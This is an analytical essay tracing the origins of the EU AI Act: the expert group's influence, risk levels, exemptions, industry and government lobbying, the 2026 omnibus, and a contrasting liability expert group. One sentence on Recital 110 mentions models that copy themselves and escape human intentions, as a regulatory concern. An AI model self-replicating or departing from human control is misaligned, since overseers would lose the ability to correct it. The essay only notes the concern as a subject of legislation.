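The AI Act allows AI that could pass for human as long as its use is disclosed, and Article 50 contains such a duty for chatbots. The expert group had recommended a similar approach in June 2019. According to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019), it wanted a "mandatory self-identification" system under which the company or authority using an AI system discloses that the system is not human.

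The Act does not apply to autonomous weapons, because it excludes military AI. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had already complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the white paper ignored the subject. They asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but gave no evidence that it had. They also noted that the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on an international ban, so a lack of support in Parliament cannot explain the omission.

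The warning about long-term risks, which the HLEG had cut to a footnote, also partly reappears in the Act. Recital 110, part of the rules for general-purpose models, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control when a model departs from human intentions. The group was no longer there to advise on this recital.

These outcomes allow a limited test of industry's influence. The opponents of red lines won on citizen scoring in April 2019, but the law later banned it, so their seats on the group did not decide the matter. They also lost in part on face recognition. The test is limited because the ban on scoring did not threaten a large European business, which left companies little reason to fight the ban after the group dissolved.

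### From two levels of risk to four

The guidelines applied the same seven requirements to every AI system. In June 2019 the HLEG recommended that EU institutions adopt a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. According to Gornet, this was the first such recommendation in the documents that led to the Act. The group also wanted a precautionary approach, under which governments can act before a danger is proven, but the Commission later toned this down.

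Germany's Data Ethics Commission was much more specific. The German government set it up in 2018 to advise on rules for data and algorithms, and it delivered its opinion in October 2019. It had 16 members, led by the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen and the lawyer Christiane Wendehorst. Most were academics, data protection officials or other public servants. Industry held about two seats, including one for Dieter Kempf, president of the industry federation BDI. Klaus Müller, head of the consumer federation vzbv, also had a seat.

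The group wanted the rules for a system to depend on how likely the system was to cause harm and how serious that harm could be. It proposed five levels:

1. Systems with little or no potential for harm would need no special rules.
2. Systems with some potential for harm would bring duties such as publishing a risk assessment.
3. For systems with regular or significant potential for harm, an authority might also have to give its approval in advance.
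4. For systems with serious potential for harm, supervisors might also monitor them continuously.
5. Systems with an unacceptable potential for harm would face a complete or partial ban.

It asked the EU to write these ideas into a regulation covering all sectors.

The white paper mentioned this scheme four months later but used only two levels, high risk and everything else. An application generally counted as high-risk only if both its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use were risky. Recruitment and remote biometric identification counted as high-risk in any sector. Applications that were not high-risk could earn a voluntary label.

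Metzinger and Coeckelbergh thought this split could become "a Trojan horse", because companies could bring anything into Europe that officials had not clearly marked as high-risk. They also argued that AI applications move between sectors and that their risks change over time. They suspected that the Commission wanted to be tough on some public sectors and leave the private sector alone. Frederike Kaltheuner, a policy fellow at Mozilla, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the suggested rules would not cover advertising technology, whatever its effects on people.

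The 2021 proposal addressed part of this criticism. It replaced the general test for risky sectors with a list of uses and had four risk levels instead of two.

Like the German scheme, the AI Act has bans at the top level and no new rules at the bottom, but the levels in between differ. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, providers check their own systems before selling them, whereas the German group wanted an authority to approve systems at its third level. The Act also has no level at which supervisors monitor a system continuously. If the Commission did borrow from the German scheme, it kept the general structure but not the strictest controls.

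The European Commission had an opportunity to borrow the five levels from the German group, since Paul Nemitz, a senior Commission official, sat on it. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment describes the levels, but as an example of national plans that could split the EU market if the EU failed to act. This is evidence that officials knew about the scheme and worried about it, and they may have wanted to forestall it as much as to copy it.

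The four levels could also have emerged without any model. Once officials had decided to ban a few uses, require disclosure from chatbots and regulate a list of high-risk systems, everything else formed a fourth category. If so, the HLEG would have contributed the disclosure duty and the ban on scoring, but not the four-level structure. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. The white paper's two levels are weak evidence against a direct German influence, because officials already knew of the German five-level scheme when they chose them.

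The wider idea of regulating by risk had too many supporters to be traced to a single group. The impact assessment cites the Council's request in June 2020 for a "risk-based, proportionate" approach. It also cites a survey of 500 companies by the German inspection association TÜV, in which 87 percent favoured risk-based regulation, although 54 percent thought that regulating AI inhibits innovation. According to Gornet, the EU's data protection regulation of 2016 already required a special assessment for high-risk processing of personal data. An HLEG without any companies could well have recommended a risk-based approach too.

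The German group had fewer industry seats than the European group, the HLEG, and gave stricter and more detailed advice, which fits the critics' theory. But the groups also had different tasks. The German government had asked mainly for advice on rules, while the HLEG also had to write voluntary guidelines and a plan for investment. That left the HLEG less time to design a system of five levels like the German one, whoever its members were.

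### The group, the Commission or older law

There are three competing explanations of the Act. The first is that the HLEG largely shaped it. The European Commission writes that the concept of trustworthiness and the seven requirements guided its legislative steps.

Palladino reached a similar conclusion by treating the group as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs and a policy goal. He collected the members' past and present affiliations. Shared organisations, such as the engineers' association IEEE, linked 29 of the 52 members, directly or through other members. Another seven, all from private firms, formed a separate network, and the remaining 16 had no links. He then coded public statements that 40 members had written, mostly before the group existed. "AI has both potential and risks" appeared in 28 cases and "human-centric AI" in 25.

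The study found one real division, over regulation. Members from business warned against heavy-handed rules, while members from civil society and the more committed experts wanted a special law. Even so, Palladino thought they were closer than in earlier debates on technology. But his method is biased towards finding agreement, because nearly anyone who writes about AI will say it has both potential and risks. He had no transcripts of the meetings, so he could not see what members said when they had to choose between two wordings.

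His evidence of influence is mainly citations of the guidelines, in several Commission documents and at least 12 other national and international policy documents from 2019 and 2020. But one citation weakens his case, because officials had decided to use the guidelines before they could know what the final version would say. The Commission's plan for AI presented them as a key to Europe's success in December 2018, four months before the final version existed.

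The concept of trust also predates the group. Gornet traces it to the Commission's strategy of April 2018, which asked for ethics guidelines and for standards that would increase consumers' trust. The group developed this into "trustworthy AI", a term that all later EU documents kept. So the group and the Commission agreed at least partly because the group had done what the Commission asked. Palladino has since joined the AI Act's Advisory Forum, according to the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Recent DCN contributions to digital policy debates*, but he wrote the study years earlier, so the appointment is no reason to distrust it.

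The second explanation is that the Commission mostly acted independently of the group. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background that officials drafted the white paper without direct input from the group and published it before the group had finished its work. Members learned about it from the press. The ideas that officials ignored included a plan for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university.

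This account of the procedure is credible and consistent with the Commission's version. But officials could still use the texts the members had already delivered without their help. Some of the ignored proposals were about money for research and teaching, which a law on AI products would not have contained anyway. The part of the white paper that the two ethicists liked best, a check on high-risk systems before sale, resembles the mandatory assessment that the HLEG had asked governments to consider in June 2019.

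Two studies of the Commission's later work support their broader complaint. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, conclude that the Commission disregarded evidence from its public consultations on several important points, including whether a single law for all sectors would work better than separate laws for each. Gornet counted 14 pages in the impact assessment on the risk-based law for all sectors and no more than five on any alternative. She suspects that officials never seriously considered the alternatives. If they had made up their minds before the consultation, a different group of experts would probably not have changed the basic design.

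The third explanation is that the proposal drew on older EU law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of its wording comes from a 2008 decision on product safety, which EU officials use as a template for laws on many kinds of goods. The checks before sale and the market surveillance authorities that enforce the rules come from the same tradition. Gornet adds that the law on medical devices was a key inspiration and that the HLEG never recommended the product-safety approach the Commission chose.

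This choice affected the substance of the law. Product-safety law places duties on the manufacturer, applies them mainly before sale and often lets the manufacturer check its own compliance. Those features suit data quality, documentation and human oversight, which a provider can build into a system, but they suit societal well-being poorly. Companies that prefer to check their own products also benefited, though they could already do so for many other goods long before the HLEG existed.

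The three explanations fit different parts of the Act. The HLEG's influence is easiest to see in the requirements for high-risk systems, where the white paper links the group's advice to the Act. Product-safety law explains how those requirements work in practice. The bans draw partly on the group's June 2019 advice, but Parliament added or widened many of them. The group's advice on risk levels was so general that the Act might have looked the same without it.

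None of this is strong evidence that industry's seats produced the Act. The requirements that most clearly show the group's influence also appear in many other organisations' ethics documents, and members do not seem to have disagreed about them. Members did disagree about whether AI needed a special law. Those who wanted one got it, though some companies had wanted one too.

Who held seats may have mattered more for the subjects the group hardly discussed. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, criticised the June 2019 document for failing to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the digital economy. Google and IBM had little reason to raise either subject. The AI Act mostly regulates systems and models one at a time and does little about the few companies that control the data and computing power. But the EU dealt with some of that power in the Digital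 Markets Act, a separate law on large platforms that the Commission proposed four months before the AI Act. Officials may have left the subject out of the AI Act because they had already assigned it to that law.

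## Where the AI Act's exemptions came from

Parliament and the Council added several of the AI Act's main exemptions during negotiations, two or three years after the HLEG closed in July 2020, so the group could have influenced these only through texts it had already written. The Commission had included three others in its 2021 proposal, and the exemption for industrial machinery came only with the 2026 omnibus.

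| Exemption | Who added it | HLEG's advice | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Commission, 2021 | Backed a binding position on autonomous weapons | Member states |
| National security | Council, 2022 | Opposed mass surveillance | Member states |
| Police face recognition | Commission, 2021 | Opposed mass surveillance, but accepted identification with a clear legal basis | Member states |
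| Research | Council, 2022, and Parliament, 2023 | No known request | Member states, with Parliament's agreement |
| Open-source release | Parliament, 2023 | No known request | Parliament |
| Filter for listed systems | Council, 2022, and Parliament, 2023 | Stricter rules where AI greatly affects people's lives | Member states and Parliament, probably under outside lobbying |
| Companies' own checks | Commission, 2021 | Mixed | Older product law, with outside lobbying in support |
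| Industrial machinery | Parliament and Council, 2026 | None, since the group had closed | Outside lobbying, with Germany's support |

### Military and national security use

Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency can use software that meets none of the Act's requirements to search phone records for suspected spies, even if a private company runs the software.

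The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only exclusively military systems, and Parliament kept that wording. The Council added exclusions for defence and national security in December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating paper dated 24 November, shows the three versions side by side.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes minutes of a November 2022 ambassadors' meeting, where France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Sweden and five other countries later supported France. The word "maintained" suggests that the Council's draft already contained the exclusion, so France defended it but may not have proposed it.

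A year later Spain chaired the Council and led its negotiations with Parliament. It told the other governments that Parliament seemed to have "no flexibility" to accept their wording, and suggested excluding only military and defence uses outright, with a separate sentence to protect governments' powers over national security. The final Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, so the governments got more than their own negotiator had thought possible. Parliament did get the word "exclusively" back, and a recital brings a system under the Act if police use it for ordinary law enforcement.

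That recital weakens the journalists' warning that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. But a government might still describe a protest as a security threat. Governments can point out that the EU treaties leave national security to member states, but Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that the EU's top court reads this exception narrowly and still applies EU law to private companies that help with security work.

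Industry's seats on the HLEG do not explain this exemption. One member worked for Airbus, but the group backed a binding position on autonomous weapons and advised governments against mass surveillance. The governments of France, Greece, Italy and Portugal did not respond to the journalists' requests for comment.

### Police use of face recognition

The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. They may use it to look for a kidnapped child, to prevent a terrorist attack or to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime. A court or an independent authority has to approve the use, though in urgent cases police can ask afterwards.

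The Commission's proposal already contained exceptions of this kind, and its list covered 32 kinds of crime. In June 2023, Parliament voted to delete all the exceptions and to ban several other practices. The Spanish presidency's November paper set out how much of Parliament's position it thought governments could accept.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency's offer, November 2023 | Final Act |
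|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police | Ban without exceptions | Ban with exceptions and safeguards | Ban with exceptions and safeguards |
| Face recognition on recorded video | Ban with a narrow exception | High-risk | High-risk |
| Emotion recognition | Ban for police, border guards, employers and schools | Ban for employers and schools | Ban for employers and schools |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Ban | Limited ban | Ban if based only on profiling |
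| Indiscriminate collection of face images | Ban | Ban | Ban |

The final Act matches the presidency's offer in every row, and that offer came from the member states.

Individual governments still lost some arguments. Maggiore and colleagues report that France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries wanted a longer list of crimes, but the final list is half as long as the one the Commission proposed. Greece demanded that prisons and border zones fall outside any ban. Spain already used predictive policing software, and its ambassador called the practice "an important tool" in October 2023, while Spain was chairing the negotiations.

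Police also got lighter duties. They register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and in an emergency they can use a system before anyone has checked that it complies. Parliament had wanted a judge to approve the use of unchecked systems on public security grounds, but the presidency told governments that the Council could not accept this.

Companies that sell surveillance software also benefit from these exceptions. France warned in November 2023 that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the rules were too strict, so at least one government was arguing for its industry as well as its police. But the minutes mostly record governments asking for powers their own officials wanted to use.

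Experts disagree about how much the exemptions will matter. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects them to have little effect, because many national and constitutional laws protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, replies that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

### Research and open-source release

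The research exemption has two parts. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research, such as a hiring algorithm a university builds to study discrimination. Article 2(8) covers work on any system before its release. A company can develop and test recruitment software without following the Act, but the exemption ends if the company tries the software on real applicants.

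Neither part of the exemption was in the Commission's proposal. The Council added both in 2022, and Parliament wrote its own version of the second in 2023. Parliament's version would have let the Commission adopt further rules against abuse of the exemption. The negotiators dropped that power but kept Parliament's limit on real-world tests.

Academics held about a third of the HLEG's seats and stood to benefit from a research exemption, but there is no sign in the published accounts of the group's advice that it asked for one. Parliament and the Council both wanted to protect research and disagreed only about the safeguards.

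Parliament alone added the exemption for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify free of charge. The Council's 2022 text, by contrast, expressly included open-source releases in its definition of general-purpose AI. In September 2023 the Spanish presidency asked governments whether they could accept Parliament's exemption as long as high-risk systems stayed covered.

The AI Act's open-source exemption, Article 2(12), does very little. It does not apply to high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. It mostly covers minimal-risk systems, which have almost no duties, so a programmer who gives away the code of a spam filter gains hardly anything from it. Open-source developers gain more from a separate provision that exempts many open general-purpose models from documentation duties. That provision was negotiated while France was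 defending its own AI companies.

### The filter for listed systems

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam grading. Under Article 6(3), a company can sell a system for one of these uses and still decide that it is not high-risk. The system is then exempt from nearly all the requirements, including those on data quality and human oversight.

The 2021 proposal classed every system intended for a listed use as high-risk. AlgorithmWatch and 118 other organisations later asked lawmakers to restore that rule, arguing that a company should not decide whether a law applies to it. By then the Council and Parliament had abandoned the rule.

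The Council's December 2022 text excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. Parliament's June 2023 text counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. The law firm CMS describes this test as an attempt to make the classification clearer. Parliament defined "significant" by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the harm, and by who could be affected. A company that thought its system did not pose such a risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to object.

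The Spanish presidency combined the two in September 2023. It set out its plan in a note to ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but providers could assess their own systems against three criteria. A provider that judged its system harmless would have to record its reasoning and register the system, and authorities could carry out random checks. Parliament wanted looser criteria for providers, although it had been the stricter side on police surveillance.

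In a paper of 13 October 2023, which Maggiore and colleagues quote, Parliament's own lawyers criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies" and thought it conflicted with the Act's general aim. Press reports called the paper a legal opinion, but when Schmalenberger requested a copy, Parliament replied that it was an informal document and that its lawyers had given no formal opinion (Schmalenberger, 2023, *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*).

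The MEPs leading the negotiations revised the text but kept the filter, according to Digital Watch's *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns*. They agreed on it with the Council on 24 October, eleven days after the lawyers' warning.

The final Act has four conditions. A listed system can escape the high-risk level if it meets any one of them:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among a large number of applications.
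- It improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by polishing the wording of a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A school could use such a system to check whether a teacher has marked some pupils unusually harshly.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents that an official will then read.

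A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, regardless of the four exemptions, as CCBE (2025), the council of European bar associations, pointed out in its reply to a Commission consultation. Profiling means using personal data to automatically evaluate things about someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that scores job applicants therefore stays high-risk even if a recruiter looks at the score only after reading every CV, but software that puts the same CVs into a standard format can be exempt.

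The profiling rule closes much of the loophole, since many of the listed uses involve evaluating individuals. The difficult cases are systems that influence a decision without scoring anyone. A tool that summarises asylum files arguably only prepares for an assessment, but an official who relies on a bad summary may wrongly reject an applicant. The scholars' blog Verfassungsblog (2024) found the exceptions somewhat disappointing because they might let dangerous systems escape regulation.

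Companies have a reasonable argument too. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, presented a study by the law professor Martin Ebers, who found too little empirical evidence behind the list of high-risk uses. If the list includes harmless systems, there should be a way to remove them. But who should decide is a separate question, and Parliament's first version would have given an authority the chance to object before a system went on sale.

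Companies also had to wait for guidance on how to use the filter. The Commission should have published guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. It released a draft in May (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

The HLEG did not propose letting companies decide whether they were covered. In June 2019 it advised considering mandatory assessments where AI could greatly affect people's lives. This resembles Parliament's significant-risk test, but the resemblance is weak evidence of the group's influence because many people in Brussels favoured regulating by risk. The filter more likely came from the lawmakers' drafts. Companies were pressing Parliament and the Council at the time to keep the high-risk category small, though no published document links the four conditions to a particular company.

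### Companies that check their own systems

Of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require inspection by an outside body. A company that makes exam-grading software, for example, assesses the software itself, signs a declaration that it complies and puts it on sale. The company is exempt only from outside inspection and still has to meet every requirement.

The Commission included this rule in its 2021 proposal. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) writes that large technology companies lobbied for self-assessment while the Commission was drafting, and that they also exerted influence through an expert group "dominated by industry representatives" (the HLEG).

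The claim about the HLEG has some support, because the group published a self-assessment checklist for developers in July 2020. But the checklist was voluntary, and in June 2019 the group had raised the possibility of mandatory audits and advance oversight. Product-safety law is a simpler explanation. The Commission used it as the template for much of the Act, and it already offered the self-assessment that companies lobbied for.

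The Commission had a choice under this template, since the same body of law requires outside inspection for some dangerous products. *The European Union's AI Act*, a book chapter, criticises the Act because many of its key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight.

### What companies asked for during the negotiations

Industry held 46 percent of the seats in the final HLEG but had a much larger share of lobbying meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counts 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations took part in 84 of them (87 percent), civil society in twelve, and academics in one. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI that year, two thirds of them with industry.

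The campaign group wants to reduce corporate influence, but it took its figures from official records. The figures cover only registered meetings and don't show who persuaded whom. Companies may also have asked for more meetings because they had more staff to send.

The papers that companies sent to governments are more informative. Meta submitted a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' layout, with the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council in three columns and "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth, where the negotiators would write their agreement. Few consumer organisations have the staff to produce anything similar.

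Comparing these papers with the final Act gives a rough measure of what the companies achieved. They fought hardest over foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT:

| Demand during the 2023 negotiations | Final Act |
|---|---|
| No duty to publish information about copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | Refused: providers must publish a summary of their training material |
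| Transparency duties only for images, audio and video (Microsoft) or deepfakes (Google) | Refused: chatbots and AI-generated text have transparency duties too |
| No reporting of environmental impact (Google, Meta) | Mostly refused: providers must document energy use |
| No required role for independent experts in checking models (Microsoft) | Granted: providers may do the testing themselves |

The companies lost three of these four points, at least in large part. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in November 2023 that they had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models, but that was before negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. The fourth point, independent checks, may have been the most valuable, because the other duties are harder to enforce if the company does its own testing.

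The companies also had government allies here. In August 2023, the United States suggested that the experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. Some 150 European companies signed an open letter against heavy regulation of these models. The chairman of Airbus, which had held a seat on the HLEG, was one of the letter's initiators. By 2023, having held a seat on the HLEG helped a company much less than having an ally among the governments negotiating the Act.

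### The AI omnibus

The 2026 omnibus amended the Act before most of it applied. It postponed the requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

For some systems the delay could last much longer. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to get a product on the market by November 2027 and avoid significant design changes after that.

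The omnibus also moved industrial machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which lists the EU's product laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but for products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU has to write similar requirements into each product's own law. A robot arm that uses AI to stop when a worker comes too close will therefore fall under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add requirements that provide a consistent level of protection and apply by August 2028, and how much manufacturers gain depends on what it writes.

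A third change narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as having a safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

The Commission proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they exempt under Article 6(3). Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the registration form, so outsiders can still see which companies use the exemption.

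No AI expert group under the Act could have advised on any of this. The negotiators reached their deal on 7 May 2026, and the Commission did not name the Advisory Forum's members until 1 June, after a long delay. Two individual advisers, the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, had more influence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its statement on the final vote, the Council of the EU traces the omnibus to their reports on Europe's economy.

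Companies had been asking for changes for years. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reports that 110 companies called for a delay in 2025 because they found the rules "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". It also names Siemens and the software company SAP among those that lobbied for revisions. Germany and then France asked for a one-year pause shortly before the Commission published its proposal. According to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*, Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken safeguards before they had a chance to work. The final delay for the listed uses was longer than the pause Germany and France had requested.

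Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed the wider digital package, which also covers data protection, largely to lobbying by big technology companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google and Meta to comment, but neither responded (*NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*).

The timing suggests that Germany and its industry were behind the machinery exemption. In April 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz appeared with Siemens executives at the Hannover trade fair and demanded relief for industrial AI from what he called a regulatory "straightjacket", according to The Next Web. Some members of Parliament wanted similar relief. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, but two weeks later they agreed to move machinery.

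The governments had first refused, so their reversal is stronger evidence of influence than the outcome alone would be. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) says that Siemens "helped secure a rollback". But the Council was also running out of time to postpone the 2 August deadline for high-risk systems, and the dispute over product laws had already delayed the deal. Governments may have given way on machinery to save the postponement.

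The machinery makers' association VDMA left a detailed record of its demands in the German parliament's lobby register:

| VDMA's demand | Final omnibus |
|---|---|
| Move machinery to Section B | Granted |
| Treat the other products in Section A the same way | Refused |
| Add no new safety requirements to machinery law | Refused |
| Narrow the term "safety component" | Partly granted, without VDMA's extra conditions |
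| Let manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure | Granted |
| Resolve overlaps between laws through delegated acts, which the Council can block more easily than implementing acts | Granted |

VDMA got three of its six demands in full, but that count understates its success. It won the point on which it wrote that it would "firmly stand", which was moving machinery out of Section A. Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed in Section A, where the Commission can only limit requirements that overlap with existing law.

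The main argument for the change was that manufacturers would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules for the same machine. VDMA argued in PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that EU law already regulated machine safety strictly, including the use of AI. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, found similar complaints in 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations. Companies mostly supported the Act's aims but struggled with overlapping documentation and unclear categories, and worried that inspection bodies lacked capacity. Hacker, Kilian and Costas recommended moving more product laws towards the Section B approach. The German AI Association supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, so the sample may lean towards companies with complaints.

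The omnibus itself responds to the argument about double regulation. One recital states that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, "without duplicating" product law, and that companies can combine the new checks with their existing ones. Another cites possible overlaps as a reason to move machinery. Both can be true if machinery law covers AI unusually thoroughly, but the recitals do not explain why a robot arm needs different treatment from a lift.

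The argument for a delay was stronger. Companies could not easily comply with requirements that did not yet have technical standards, and many countries had not set up the authorities meant to enforce them. Those problems justified more time, but not letting old models stay on sale unchanged afterwards. Foo reported for Reuters that the European Consumer Organisation regretted the weaker Act, while CCIA thought lawmakers should have gone further. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* described the original simplifications as modest and said the negotiators had watered them down, but it welcomed the delay and the change for machinery.

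## A contrasting case: the EU expert group on liability

On 9 March 2018, the Commission invited applications for both the HLEG and a second group that would deal with AI, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The second group had to advise on who should pay when technology causes harm. Industry held slightly less than half of the HLEG's seats but none in the part of the liability group that studied new technologies.

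### Two formations

The group worked in two "formations" with different members and tasks. The Commission's industry department, DG GROW, ran the product liability formation alone. It ran the new technologies formation jointly with the justice department and DG CNECT, the department that ran the HLEG, according to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from CLEPA, the association of European car parts makers.

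The new technologies formation had 16 members, nearly all of them legal academics. One was Christiane Wendehorst, who also helped lead Germany's Data Ethics Commission. None of the members represented a company, a consumer organisation or a trade union. A Madrid university and the law firm Cooley, both from the product liability formation, had observer status. Cooley (2018) announced that its partner Rod Freeman, who advises large technology companies on product launches and lawsuits, had joined the expert group. Industry therefore had an indirect connection to the academics' work.

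The product liability formation had a wider membership of government representatives, organisations and private experts, according to Freshfields' *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*. The governments included those of countries in EFTA, a group of non-EU states such as Norway. At least two law firms with corporate clients took part, including Freshfields itself. The formation's main task was to help the Commission write guidance on the Product Liability Directive, the 1985 law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products.

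Both formations discussed whether to make it easier for victims to prove their case and whether manufacturers should pay for defects nobody could have foreseen. The academics produced 34 joint findings, but the wider formation left enough disputes open for the Commission to draft a separate paper on "issues on which experts could not reach a consensus", according to *European Product Liability Directive*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells on JD Supra.

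This comparison is in some ways better than the one with the HLEG, because both formations worked on similar questions in the same months. But governments may have disagreed for reasons unrelated to industry, such as loyalty to their own legal systems. The wider formation was also mainly interpreting an existing law, while the academics could propose new ones.

### Strict liability and fault liability

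*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives the example of a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory. Its sensors fail, and it drives out into the street and hits a passer-by.

Under fault liability, the factory owes compensation only if the passer-by can prove that the company or its staff did something wrong, such as skipping maintenance. If everyone was careful and the sensors failed anyway, the factory pays nothing. Under strict liability, the factory pays even if nobody was careless, because it ran the dangerous machine and benefited from it. It can then try to recover the money from the robot's maker.

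Strict liability has precedent in European law. Germany, for example, applies it to people who keep a car, and deliberately left that rule unchanged when it adapted its traffic law to automated vehicles.

### What the academics advised

The new technologies formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. It studied self-driving cars, smart homes, medical software, drones and other cases with the help of technical experts in each field. Its members could therefore learn how the products worked from experts who did not hold seats.

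In November 2019 the formation recommended strict liability for operators of technology that runs in public places and can typically cause serious harm, such as vehicles, drones and heavy delivery robots. It generally left out smart home appliances. It also doubted that strict liability suited stationary surgical and industrial robots, because few people come near them and contracts or workers' compensation schemes already protect those who do.

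The members argued at length about who should pay for accidents with self-driving cars. Manufacturers can do most to prevent them, but owners decide when and where to drive. The group settled on the "operator", meaning whoever both controls the risk and benefits from the technology. A company that continuously updates a car's maps and software may have more control than the owner, in which case the company would pay.

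The formation also wanted to make it easier for victims to prove their case. It said manufacturers should build in logs where these are needed to find out what went wrong. If the logs are missing, or the victim cannot access them, a court should presume whatever the victim needed the logs to prove. A company that broke a safety rule should have to show that the breach did not cause the damage the rule was meant to prevent. If proving carelessness would be disproportionately difficult or expensive, the defendant should have to prove that it was careful.

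Some of the advice was cautious. Victims would normally still have to prove what caused their harm, and the members warned that compulsory insurance could keep a technology off the market if no insurer would cover it. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Bertolini and Episcopo, 2021) criticised the formation for relying mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing the substance of the law. Even so, the formation's advice was firmer than the HLEG's suggestion that governments consider mandatory assessments for some AI.

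### What became of the advice

Two months after the report came out, Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer told Parliament's legal affairs committee that it was not the Commission's official position, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Parliament was keener, and in October 2020 it passed a complete draft regulation on AI liability, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI liability in Europe* (2022).

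The European Commission made two proposals in September 2022. The first, the AI liability directive, dealt with claims based on fault, and the Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* (2022) limited it to access to evidence and the burden of proof. The second would replace the Product Liability Directive. Parliament and the Council adopted the new product liability rules in October 2024, but the Commission withdrew the AI liability proposal a year later.

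The table compares the academics' main recommendations with the withdrawn proposal and with the law the EU adopted. For product liability, the third column follows the agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

| Advice, November 2019 | AI liability proposal, 2022 | EU law as adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators of some dangerous technology | Left to a later review | No such rule | Dropped |
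| Compulsory insurance where harm could be frequent or severe | Left to a later review | No new duty for AI | Dropped |
| Defendant must disprove carelessness if proof is too hard for the victim | Only if the defendant withholds evidence | No such rule | Dropped |
| Companies answer for autonomous systems as they do for human helpers | Not included | No such rule | Dropped |
| Manufacturers build in logs where appropriate | Relies on the AI Act | Logs required for high-risk systems | Weakened |
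| Missing or withheld logs count against the defendant | Court presumes a breach of duty if the defendant withholds evidence | Court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence | Weakened |
| Breaking a safety rule shifts the burden of proof | Court can presume that the breach influenced the AI | Court presumes a defect | Weakened |
| Manufacturer must disprove a defect if proof is too hard for the victim | Not included | Court presumes a defect if the victim shows that one is likely | Weakened |
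| No defence for defects that science could not yet detect | Not included | Defence kept, but the manufacturer must follow the science while it controls the product | Weakened |
| Manufacturers pay for defects caused by later updates | Not included | Included | Taken up |
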